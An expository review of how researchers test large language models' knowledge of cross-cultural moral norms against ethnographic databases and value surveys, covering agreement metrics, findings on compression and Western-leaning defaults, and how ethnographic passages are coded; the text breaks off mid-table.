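# Testing whether language models capture cross-cultural moral variation using ethnographic records

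## What is being tested, and against what

Moral norms are a society's shared judgements about what conduct is right, wrong, required or forbidden, and they vary widely between societies. After a killing, for example, some societies expect the victim's kinsmen to kill in return, some regard a payment as equally good, and some forbid revenge altogether. Anthropologists have described such differences for well over a century. Their books form the core of the ethnographic record, the written descriptions of societies made mostly by fieldworkers who lived among them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a vast amount of text, very little of which is ethnography. Researchers want to know whose norms these models absorb and which societies' norms they can report correctly.

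The revenge question has two forms. The first, "Is it right for a man to avenge his brother?", names no society, and a model's answers to questions of this form make up its default profile. The second, "Did the Haida of the nineteenth century expect a man to avenge his brother?", is a named-society prompt. It tests what the model knows about a particular people, regardless of how it would answer the first question.

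The two kinds of answer have to be tested differently. An answer about the Haida can be correct or mistaken, at least where someone reliably recorded what the Haida did. It is simple to check against coded records, which are tables made from ethnographies that give each society a fixed value on each variable. One such variable, D-PLACE's *Revenge Related Norms [SCCS1774]*, has five possible values, ranging from a ban on revenge, through indifference, to a duty to take revenge on the culprit alone. A default answer does not belong to any one society in such a table, so one can only measure which societies' norms it is closest to.

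Success at one task says little about success at the other. A historian of feuding can report exactly whom a clan would have killed and still think the whole business barbaric, and a model can likewise combine a default against revenge with an accurate account of a people who required it. The opposite case is easier to miss. Suppose a model answers "forbidden" for every people on the list. It will be right about each society that does forbid revenge without any information about that society, because its default happens to match. Only societies that depart from the default can show whether the name in the prompt did any work. *The Culture Within* (2026) builds this separation into its design: it presents situations to models with no cultural evidence at all, and then again with the country named. (A country is a much coarser unit than the societies of a coded record, which are usually named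 peoples at a stated place and date.)

Even a model's default profile depends on how it is measured. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that models may give curated answers to a direct questionnaire about values, so it instead scores the advice they give on personal dilemmas such as arranged marriage. Similarly, *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes that a model might endorse steep hierarchy on an abstract questionnaire and then draft a blunt workplace email.

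### How norms get into a model

In the first stage of training, a program cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token by computing a probability for every possible one. The program then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A model can learn moral associations from text that nobody has labelled as moral. For example, weights that link an unavenged brother with shame are better at predicting the ending of "he could not show his face in the village until he had avenged his brother", so training strengthens that link. Newspaper reports and court judgments that treat private revenge as plain murder strengthen the link between revenge and murder. Both links can persist in the same weights, and the words of the prompt, such as the name of a people, determine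 which has more influence on the answer. If the prompt names no people, the answer will tend to follow whatever was most common in training text of the same general kind.

Much of this material is never stated as an explicit rule. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points to sayings, metaphors and habitual word pairings, which carry values that their writers may not notice. These become part of what a model learns, whether or not anyone intended it.

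Developers then train the model further on human preferences. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, a separate model learns to predict their marks, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that this predictor scores highly. If the raters dislike answers that approve of revenge killings, such answers become rare. This most directly changes the default profile. The model can keep the associations it needs to describe a feud, since raters may well reward an accurate description. But the training can also make the model soften its account of a society that required revenge killings. A wrong answer about a named society can therefore come from missing knowledge or from a learned reluctance, and scoring answers only as right or wrong does not show which.

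The choice of raters matters because societies disagree about what counts as harmful or offensive. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues ask whose feedback AI companies use and whose writing makes up the original text. People outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to produce writing that the companies can easily collect. English also far outweighs other languages in that text.

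Societies differ in the kind of text that records their norms, as well as the amount. A people that writes about itself leaves laws, sermons, novels, letters of advice, and many arguments about all of these. Its norms appear as things "we" do and "you" must do, often taken for granted and often contested. If only outsiders described a people, its norms appear in the third person in a handful of books, in sentences such as "the so-and-so regard revenge as a duty." Such text would probably help a model with prompts that name the society but barely affect its default, since the norm always appears with the society's name. The text also carries the outsider's attitude. A missionary may report a custom and condemn it in the same sentence, and if he misunderstood it, there may be no second account to compare with his.

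Outsiders wrote most of the ethnographic record. Giuliano and Nunn (2018) explain in *Ancestral Characteristics of Modern Populations* that, for parts of the world without a written history, the information comes from the earliest observers, some from as late as the twentieth century. Murdock and White (1969) report in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* that native English speakers were the principal authorities for 62 per cent of their 186 societies. Native speakers of Bantu or other African languages were the principal authorities for two, although the sample includes 28 societies from sub-Saharan Africa.

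The ethnographic records also have a gap, since the largest coded table includes few European peoples. According to Giuliano and Nunn, these peoples had been writing for centuries, so scholars left the study of them to historians. The table's coverage is therefore among the worst for some of the peoples who wrote much of the text a model learns from.

### The records

Five sources supply most of the material for tests of this kind, but only the Human Relations Area Files, whose online edition is eHRAF World Cultures, contain the full texts of ethnographies. SFU Library's *Human Relations Area Files Guide* puts the collection at nearly a million pages on more than 360 cultures. Trained anthropologists have indexed each paragraph under a standard list of subjects, according to NKU's *eHRAF World Cultures Available Now* (2021), so a reader can find the passages on one subject for one people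 without guessing which words the ethnographer used. Someone must still interpret those passages.

The Ethnographic Atlas is a coded record of preindustrial societies across the world, which the American anthropologist George Peter Murdock began publishing in instalments in the 1960s. It deals mainly with kinship and marriage, with some variables on subsistence, religion and the division of labour. Klemp (2026), in *What Oral Traditions Are About and What They Say*, counts 104 variables, each with values for about 960 societies on average.

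Murdock and Douglas White then made the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 well-described societies chosen so that few share recent ancestry or borrowed customs. They tied each society to a particular place and date. The Babylonians, for example, are described as they were at the end of Hammurabi's reign. Many researchers have since coded the same 186 societies, so the sample now has 1,717 variables by Klemp's count, including the revenge variable. The average variable has values for only about 105 societies.

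D-PLACE, the Database of Places, Language, Culture and Environment, gathers such tables online. It launched with the Atlas and a table of 339 hunter-gatherer societies by the archaeologist Lewis Binford (Kirby, Gray and colleagues, 2016, *D-PLACE*). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology reports that the database has since added the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and a dataset on western North America. For each society, it lists coordinates, a language and the year the description refers to.

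Those labels matter because one name can cover groups that lived differently. Kirby and colleagues give the example of the Pumé of Venezuela. The Atlas relies on an account of Pumé on the Cinaruco River, who got about half their living from crops and pigs. Binford relied more on work with savanna Pumé, and his figures attribute the whole living to hunting, gathering and fishing. "How do the Pumé live?" has two correct answers, so a fair prompt that names a society has to state the place and the date.

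Unlike all of these, the Seshat Global History Databank uses the polity, a past state or other political community, as its unit. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, describe an extract with 36,000 data points on more than 600 polities, most of them agrarian societies between about 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. A value can change within a polity's lifetime, and the coders mark whether they found direct evidence for a feature or inferred it. Each value comes with a written justification. D-PLACE has no comparable explanatory text, but it attaches references to its data points where it can. Hauser and colleagues are therefore too harsh on it when they say that the older anthropological tables do not link individual facts to their sources.

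Studies give different totals for the number of societies in the Atlas, and most of the differences are easy to explain. The table grew from 862 societies in the 1967 version, according to an unsigned blog post, *ethnographic atlas* (2007), to more than 1,250 by 1969, according to Murdock and White. The digitised release of 1999 has 1,267 rows, but the Chilcotin and the Tokelau each appear twice, which leaves 1,265 societies, as Giuliano and Nunn point out. D-PLACE reports 1,291 because it includes two later supplements, which cover ten peoples of Siberia and seventeen of easternmost Europe. Adding these to 1,265 gives 1,292, so one society remains unaccounted for. "Over 1,200" is a rounded form of any of the later figures.

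### Measuring agreement

Once a model has answered, the researcher needs a number for how well the answers fit the record. Four measures recur in this literature.

Correlation suits quantities. Suppose that 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of people in four societies approve of revenge, and that a model estimates 40, 50, 45 and 55 per cent. For each society, take the measured figure's distance from the measured average (40) and multiply it by the estimate's distance from the average estimate (47.5). Then add up the products and scale the total so that it must lie between −1 and 1. With x for the measured figures, y for the estimates and a bar for an average:

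r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 400 / √(2,000 × 125) = 0.8

The correlation across societies for a single norm, as here, is the model's pattern accuracy. A value of 0.8 is high because the model ranks the societies in nearly the right order. But its estimates span 15 points, while the measured figures span 60. Compression, the spread of the estimates divided by the measured spread, is therefore 0.25, so the model makes the four societies look far too alike. Its estimates are also 7.5 points too high on average, and neither error lowers the correlation.

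Cohen's kappa, which suits categories, measures agreement between two coders, or between a model and a coder, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people read about 100 societies, decide for each whether revenge was a duty, and agree on 84. If each answers "yes" for 50 societies, they would agree on half by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. If each answers "yes" for 90, the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 84 agreements are then barely better than chance, and kappa drops to (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

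Lopsided answers cause the same problem when a model is scored against an answer key. If eight of ten societies permit revenge and two forbid it, Model A can answer "permits" every time and get eight right. Model B, which is correct on six of the permitting societies and both of the forbidding ones, also gets eight right.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 80% |
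| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.5% |
| F1 score for "forbids" | 0 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates calculated separately for each correct answer. Model A scores 100 per cent on the permitting societies and 0 per cent on the forbidding ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as the average result from flipping a coin. With four possible answers, random guessing would average 25 per cent.

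The F1 score is calculated for one answer, here "forbids", and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "forbids" answers that are correct. Model B gives that answer four times and is right twice, so its precision is 0.5. Recall is the share of the forbidding societies that the model correctly identifies. Model B identifies both, so its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, a kind of average that stays low if either rate is low. For Model B it is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. Model A never answers "forbids", so its F1 is 0 by convention. The scores change considerably if F1 is calculated for "permits" instead. Model A then has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, slightly above Model B's 0.86. Many studies therefore calculate F1 for every possible answer and report the average, known as macro-F1, which is 0.44 for Model A and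 0.76 for Model B.

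## Comparing models with surveys of living populations

Most of the evidence on whose norms a model absorbs comes from surveys. Survey organisations ask people in dozens of countries the same questions, and a researcher can ask a model those questions and compare the answers. The usual choice is the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of adults answer questions about religion, politics, family life and trust. In one section, respondents rate how far acts such as divorce, bribery and wife-beating can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

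### Early findings

In 2023 Atari and colleagues gave the survey to OpenAI's GPT without naming any country. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they correlated the model's answers with the national averages across 262 survey variables. The correlation was lower for nations culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with a published distance) and higher for nations with a higher Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of income, schooling and life expectancy (r = 0.85). GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

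That is a finding about the default profile. It leaves open whether the model could have reported Ethiopian answers if someone had asked for them. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, did ask by country, using GPT-3 and some smaller models. They took pairs of statements such as "In Ethiopia getting a divorce is right" and "In Ethiopia getting a divorce is wrong", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the last word:

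moral score = log [P("right") / P("wrong")]

They averaged this score over five pairs of opposites. Across 1,028 combinations of country and topic from the World Values Survey, GPT-3's scores correlated with the survey at 0.41, or at 0.35 when the model answered multiple-choice questions instead. The correlation reached 0.85 when no country was named and the comparison was with English speakers' ratings of mostly uncontroversial acts. The fit was better for rich Western countries than for other countries.

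The direction of the errors also differed between the rich West and other countries. GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable respondents outside the rich West found abortion, euthanasia and casual sex, and underestimated how acceptable those in the rich West found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. Both errors make the two groups of countries look more alike than they are. But GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable wife-beating and political violence are outside the rich West, which looks more like a stereotype.

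Ramezani and Xu also checked for contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training text. GPT-3 had scored higher (0.50 to 0.66) on a second survey, by the Pew Research Center, and could reproduce sentences from that survey's website. But the country scores it produced did not match the published ones, so it had apparently not memorised the results.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers that five GPT models give by default with those they give when asked to answer as someone from a particular country. The version published in 2024 includes GPT-4o. The study uses ten survey questions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combine into a map, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Each country and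 each model is a point on the map, and the distance between a model and a country measures the error. By default, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country brought GPT-4o closer to the survey for 71 per cent of the 107 countries and territories, and GPT-4-turbo for 81 per cent.

The share of countries that improve is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-3 moved closer for 80 per cent of them, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11, while GPT-4o's fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The effect also varied widely by country. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43, and naming Switzerland raised it from 0.45 to 2.48. Although GPT-4o's default answers were very close to Finland's, it portrayed Finland much less accurately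 than Jordan when each was named.

Developers have since replaced every model in these three studies, and researchers have changed what they measure. More recent work tests separately whether a model makes societies look too alike and whether it ranks the wrong societies highest, two errors that a single distance or correlation cannot tell apart.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. It compares models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios in 2023 and 2024, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations, for example arguing at a party or kissing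 in a public park. Some scenarios, such as bargaining in a restaurant, are closer to manners than to morals.

The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give. After exploring the data from GPT-5, they publicly registered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held for all three models.

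The two main measures are compression (the spread of the estimates divided by the measured spread, here as standard deviations) and pattern accuracy (the correlation across societies). Eriksson and colleagues calculate both for every scenario and then average over the 150. An invented example with four societies shows that a model can be perfect on one measure and useless on the other:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 | Compression | Pattern accuracy |
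|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model A | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model B | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Model A ranks the societies correctly but understates the differences between them, while Model B produces differences of the right size but between the wrong societies.

The real models did poorly on both measures:

| Model | Compression | Pattern accuracy | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
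|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The estimated differences between societies were less than half their measured size, and the models' estimates only weakly matched the survey pattern of which societies were stricter about which issues. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the survey averages and in the models' answers. Correcting for this noise raises compression to between 0.47 and 0.54 and pattern accuracy to between 0.26 and 0.40. Asking the question more directly, or using a scale from 0 to 100, still left compression well below 1.

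The last column shows that, within any one society, the models could usually distinguish the more acceptable scenarios from the less acceptable ones. On average, a model's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than were the ratings of 46 to 82 per cent of that society's respondents, depending on the model. However, the respondents were giving their own opinions, not trying to guess the average. The models were therefore good at estimating what people generally find rude, but much worse at estimating how that differs from place to place.

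Stretching the models' compressed estimates would probably add error unless their pattern accuracy also improved. If a model's estimates have pattern accuracy r and can be stretched or shrunk around their average, the squared error is smallest when their spread is r times the measured spread, meaning that compression equals r. GPT-5 had a pattern accuracy of 0.27, so its compression should have been about 0.27, but it was 0.49. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over many scenarios, but it suggests that the models' estimates already vary more than their knowledge justifies.

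The models captured the pattern of differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's pattern accuracy averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, against 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, and the other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Survey respondents had also said whether a critic would object to each scenario as vulgar, inconsiderate or nonsensical. The larger the share who chose vulgarity, the better the models distinguished the societies, even after allowing for how much the societies differed (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). Objections about inconsiderateness showed almost no such link. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgar conduct. This seems plausible, since a guidebook is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than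 about talking. However, the study covered only 15 behaviours, and kissing, flirting and swearing account for most of the high vulgarity scores.

The models' error also tended to be lower for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77 across the 85 societies with a Human Development Index. This may reflect the Western bias found in the early studies, but more developed societies also tended to have less unusual norms and ratings that varied more from one scenario to another. Either property can lower a model's error regardless of how much information the model has about the society. For example, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents did, so their error will be larger where respondents use only a narrow part of the scale.

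When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both properties, the standardised effect of development shrank to between −0.17 and +0.15. Only GPT-5 and Gemini still performed significantly better for developed societies. The adjustment may go too far, because development and the range of ratings are closely related (r = 0.71).

Another of their analyses measures how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average the models' estimates recover, where 1 would be full recovery. All four models did best on the 22 Asian societies (0.26 to 0.44). They did no better on the 38 Western societies (0.18 to 0.29) than on the 16 African ones (0.18 to 0.33). These results count against the idea that the models have simply learned the most about the West. A Western society may get a low error mainly because it is close to what the model would have estimated anyway.

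The main prompts were in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated the test in the language of the original questionnaire. Pattern accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimates spread out, sometimes by a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 lost most of its compression, going from 0.41 to 0.82, but its pattern accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so much of the added spread evidently did not match the real differences between societies. A change of language can shift how a model uses the rating scale, and giving each society its own language then pushes the estimates apart whether or not the societies differ. Algeria and Saudi Arabia avoid this problem because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the measured differences between them in either English or Arabic.

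The models also had trouble judging how norms had changed over time. An earlier survey had covered 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers could ask the models to estimate what people would have said twenty years before. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini for 65 per cent. Always guessing that the norm had loosened would have scored 56 per cent. This suggests that models may also do poorly in tests against ethnographies, which often describe a society as it was a century ago.

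Eriksson and colleagues did not test the newer models that have come out since, though they used several of them, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to check their manuscript.

### The default profile

Eriksson and colleagues also had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared this default profile with the profiles the same model had produced for the 90 named societies. For three of the models, the default profile was closest to the one for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the one for Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close.

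This agrees with the early studies, but the comparison with real Americans does not. In a ranking of all 90 surveyed societies by their distance from a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default was thus closer to the model's own picture of American norms than to the norms American respondents reported. A likely reason is that a model draws on much the same English text when a prompt names no country as when it names the United States, and that text need not match what Americans say in a survey.

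Atari and colleagues and Tao and colleagues compared the default only with survey answers, so they could not have seen this difference. They also asked about broad values such as religion and respect for authority. Western countries may differ more from the rest of the world on these values than on singing or eating in public. The findings are compatible because a default can lean towards Western answers on values without matching any one country's everyday norms. The distances are also small. On a scale five points long, the default was 0.11 to 0.20 points from the nearest named society and 0.19 to 0.30 from the average of all 90. If a model makes societies look alike, its default will not be very far from any of them.

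Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested for a lean towards particular countries across more languages. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), they gave ten American, European and Chinese models 63 survey questions in the languages of 11 countries. Wherever the models came from, their answers leaned towards those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Asking a model to answer as an Iranian, for example, brought its answers closer to the Iranian survey than asking in Persian did. Combining the two methods worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

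They also found that when the prompt did not ask for a human point of view, the models sometimes answered as people and sometimes as machines. GPT-4 rated leisure time as very important on some runs and as not at all important on others, where its stated reason was that an artificial intelligence does not need it. Tao and colleagues avoided this by telling the model that it was "an average human being", but the result then depends on what kind of person the model treats as average.

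### Why the published figures disagree

Eriksson and colleagues report weak pattern accuracy, whereas *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models on the World Values Survey and reports correlations of about 0.90 for the best of them. Most of this apparent difference is explained by what each correlation is calculated across.

| Source | The correlation runs across | Value |
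|---|---|---|
| Ramezani and Xu, GPT-3 | Countries and topics together | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| *EvalMORAAL*, best three models | Countries and topics together | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Scenarios, within one society | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Societies, for one scenario | 0.23 to 0.33 |

*EvalMORAAL* pools 1,045 combinations of country and topic. People nearly everywhere condemn terrorism much more strongly than divorce, and a model that reproduces this difference gets credit for it even if it captures nothing about any particular country. If differences between topics made up 80 per cent of the variance in the survey, a model that gave Sweden, Pakistan and every other country the worldwide average for each topic would reach a correlation of √0.80, or 0.89.

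The gap between the first two rows of the table reflects real improvement in the models, since a difference in measures cannot explain it. But how a model is questioned matters about as much as which model it is. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group at Utrecht University, tested GPT-4o on the same survey and obtained 0.50. In *EvalMORAAL*, GPT-4o reached 0.89. The earlier prompt asked only for a rating. The later one told the model to recall the country's norms, reason step by step and then give a rating, and the researchers averaged five such ratings.

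Other changes make the two papers hard to compare. The earlier paper counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which pulls a country's average towards "never justifiable", while *EvalMORAAL* counted them as the midpoint. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.04 to 0.66 although both figures come from word probabilities, and nothing in the published methods accounts for a jump of that size. Probability scores can also go wrong because of how the statements are worded. Ramezani and Xu compared the last words of their paired statements, which makes sense for "right" and "wrong" but not for "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", since both end in the same word.

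These choices also affect the regional gap. *EvalMORAAL* reports an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, and suggests a lack of training data as one possible cause. That may be right, but treating refusals as neutral distorts the survey averages most in countries where many people decline to answer. The gap also has not been adjusted in the way that shrank the development effect in the study of everyday norms.

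Researchers also disagree about compression. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* before Eriksson and colleagues did. The variance was 0.075 for the World Values Survey scores and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the models' scores. The models' standard deviations were therefore 0.23 to 0.53 times the survey's, a range that includes the ratios for all four of the newer models. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Mohammadi and colleagues tested small, old models and used differences in log probabilities, which are not in the same units as survey ratings.

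Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, by contrast, found that models' answers varied across countries about as much as people's did. Differences in method probably explain most of the contrast. They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the same standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.25 if the average answer is 2 but as 0.125 if it is 4. They also asked each model to answer as one person from the country, in whole numbers, while Eriksson and colleagues asked for an estimated average with decimals. If the true averages in two countries are 2.4 and 2.6, whole-number answers of 2 and 3 make the gap five times too large. Llama, asked to reply as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade, my answer is…", and playing a national character in this way may exaggerate differences further.

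Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared story morals written by people and models instead of using rating scales. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages and had three readers in each language write the moral of every story. The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini were closer in meaning to the readers' morals than the readers' were to one another, and a separate group of readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. However, the models' morals varied less across languages than the readers' did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. The models also favoured common values, such as security and benevolence, and put less emphasis on power and pleasure.

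This fits the finding that models flatten differences, but it is weak evidence about culture. The readers' morals were hardly more similar within a language than between languages (a difference of 0.011 on a baseline of 0.42), so there was little cultural variation for a model to capture. The study also compares one model with hundreds of people, and a single person who wrote all 14 morals for a story would repeat herself too.

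### What national surveys leave out

Nearly all of this work treats a country as a culture. Ramezani and Xu say that this does not fully represent the cultures within a country, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn call it "a gross simplification". The case for using countries is mainly practical. Surveys report results by country, countries do differ, and a country's school system and laws give its inhabitants something in common. The Turkish average is the right comparison for someone who wants to know how a typical Turkish respondent would answer.

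A national average can badly misrepresent the norms of a people within the country. If half the inhabitants belong to a group where 90 per cent approve of revenge, and half to a group where 10 per cent do, the national average is 50 per cent, which describes neither group. A model that estimated 50 per cent would match the national average exactly, even if it could not estimate the figure for either group. Averaging also narrows the range of norms tested. When each people is weighted by its size, the variance between countries cannot exceed the variance between peoples, and it will usually be smaller. A model that captures half the spread between national averages may therefore capture much less of the spread between peoples.

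The choice of respondents narrows the range further. In the average society in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, 70 per cent of respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students in particular. Its pattern accuracy against the student respondents was 0.30, only slightly higher than the 0.28 it reached with the general prompt. They also found that the averages for students and for the full sample were almost identical, but this is limited reassurance because most of the full sample were students. Better evidence is that three values measured in the same survey, including belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative data. Nobody has made the same check for the everyday norms.

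Some questions were not asked in the countries where the answers would be most distinctive. The survey did not ask about kissing in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, or about flirting in Kuwait. Other questions change meaning in translation. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the World Values Survey's item on "having casual sex" became sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in German, and sex outside marriage in Arabic. The German and Egyptian averages on this item are therefore partly answers to different questions, and a model would have to account for the wording to estimate both correctly.

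Small-scale societies hardly appear in these surveys. The data that Atari and colleagues used contain about 1,450 respondents per nation, so a people that makes up one in a thousand of the population would supply one or two of them. When the same researchers compared GPT with 31 populations on a test of how people group objects, the Mapuche of South America were the only group whose data came from face-to-face interviews instead of a website. Surveys also cannot reach past peoples such as the nineteenth-century Haida. For peoples like these, researchers can compare models with ethnographers' accounts, but someone must first turn those accounts into coded records.

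## How ethnographies are turned into data on morals

Ethnographers seldom list a people's morals in one place. A judgement about theft may appear in a chapter on gardens, and one about cowardice in the story of a raid. To turn such passages into a table, researchers must choose which behaviours to look for, find the passages about them and decide what each passage implies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) describe these steps in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* in enough detail to show where their numbers come from.

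### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry and colleagues tested the theory that moral rules are solutions, some evolved and some invented, to the recurring problems of living and working together. They call this theory morality-as-cooperation. They take their list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's outcome depends on what others do. Cooperation is possible only in non-zero-sum games, where both sides can gain.

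The theory distinguishes seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. Helping kin spreads the genes that relatives share. Helping one's group solves coordination problems, in which everyone gains by settling on the same plan. Reciprocating, which includes taking revenge as well as returning favours, protects exchange from people who take without giving. The other four settle conflicts with less harm than fighting: displaying bravery, deferring to a stronger rival, dividing what both sides want, and leaving it to whoever had it first.

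If morality consists of such solutions, people everywhere should regard all seven behaviours as morally good. A society that thought one of them bad would count against the theory. However, Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn a cooperative act that interferes with some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank.

### From the archive to the coding sheet

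Curry and colleagues took their text from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive whose indexers have labelled each paragraph by subject. They used 60 well-described societies, which the archive's staff had drawn at random within each region of the world. They first extracted every paragraph indexed under Ethics (2,519) or Norms (1,605). The Ethics heading covers ideals such as honesty and courage, and people's attitudes to breaches of them. Norms is broader and includes customs and taboos of every kind.

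Moral judgements also appear under other headings, so in a second search Curry and colleagues looked for each of the seven behaviours separately, using terms listed in a supplement. For property, they combined index headings such as Property Offenses with a word search that required both a moral word, such as "duty", "virtue" or "blame", and a word such as "steal", "thief" or "own". This search produced 1,737 paragraphs. After they removed 2,401 duplicates, the total was 2,519 + 1,605 + 1,737 − 2,401 = 3,460 paragraphs, or about 607,000 words. The paragraphs came from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009, with a median date of 1967.

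The codebook gives each behaviour a short definition and a list of examples. "Helping family members" includes caring for a frail relative, passing on property to one's children and avenging a relative's death. For every paragraph, the coders made seven decisions about moral valence, meaning whether the text presents a behaviour as morally good or bad. They entered 1 for good and −1 for bad, and made no entry if the paragraph contained no evidence of either. Condemnation of the opposite behaviour also counted as 1, so a remark that people despise thieves was evidence that they value respect for property.

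If an ethnographer used moral vocabulary such as "family loyalty" or "property rights", the coders could enter a 1 without any further sign of approval. This probably makes positive codes easier to obtain than negative ones, because the usual English names for these behaviours (loyalty, courage, fairness) are words of praise. Disapproving names exist, such as "nepotism", which was among the search terms, but ethnographers have less occasion to use them.

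The coders had no code for indifference. Curry and colleagues told a reviewer that they would have noticed any society described as indifferent to one of the seven behaviours, but found none. But ethnographers are more likely to record what people care about than what they are indifferent to.

### Three coders

Curry and Mullins each coded all 3,460 paragraphs, making seven decisions per paragraph, or 24,220 each. They then conferred and kept the 1,426 paragraphs with relevant material. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded those paragraphs independently and agreed with Curry and Mullins on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions (87 per cent).

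Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only .58. The article does not print the chance rate, but one can work backwards from the other two figures:

κ = (0.872 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695) = 0.58

Chance alone would have produced agreement on nearly 70 per cent of the decisions, because most paragraphs concern only one or two of the seven behaviours and both sides therefore left most of the boxes empty.

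Kappa varied widely between the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Kappa | Final paragraphs: good | Final paragraphs: bad | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | .52 | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping the group | .47 | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | .66 | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | .65 | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | .56 | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | .14 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
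| Respecting property | .75 | 218 | 1 | 54 |

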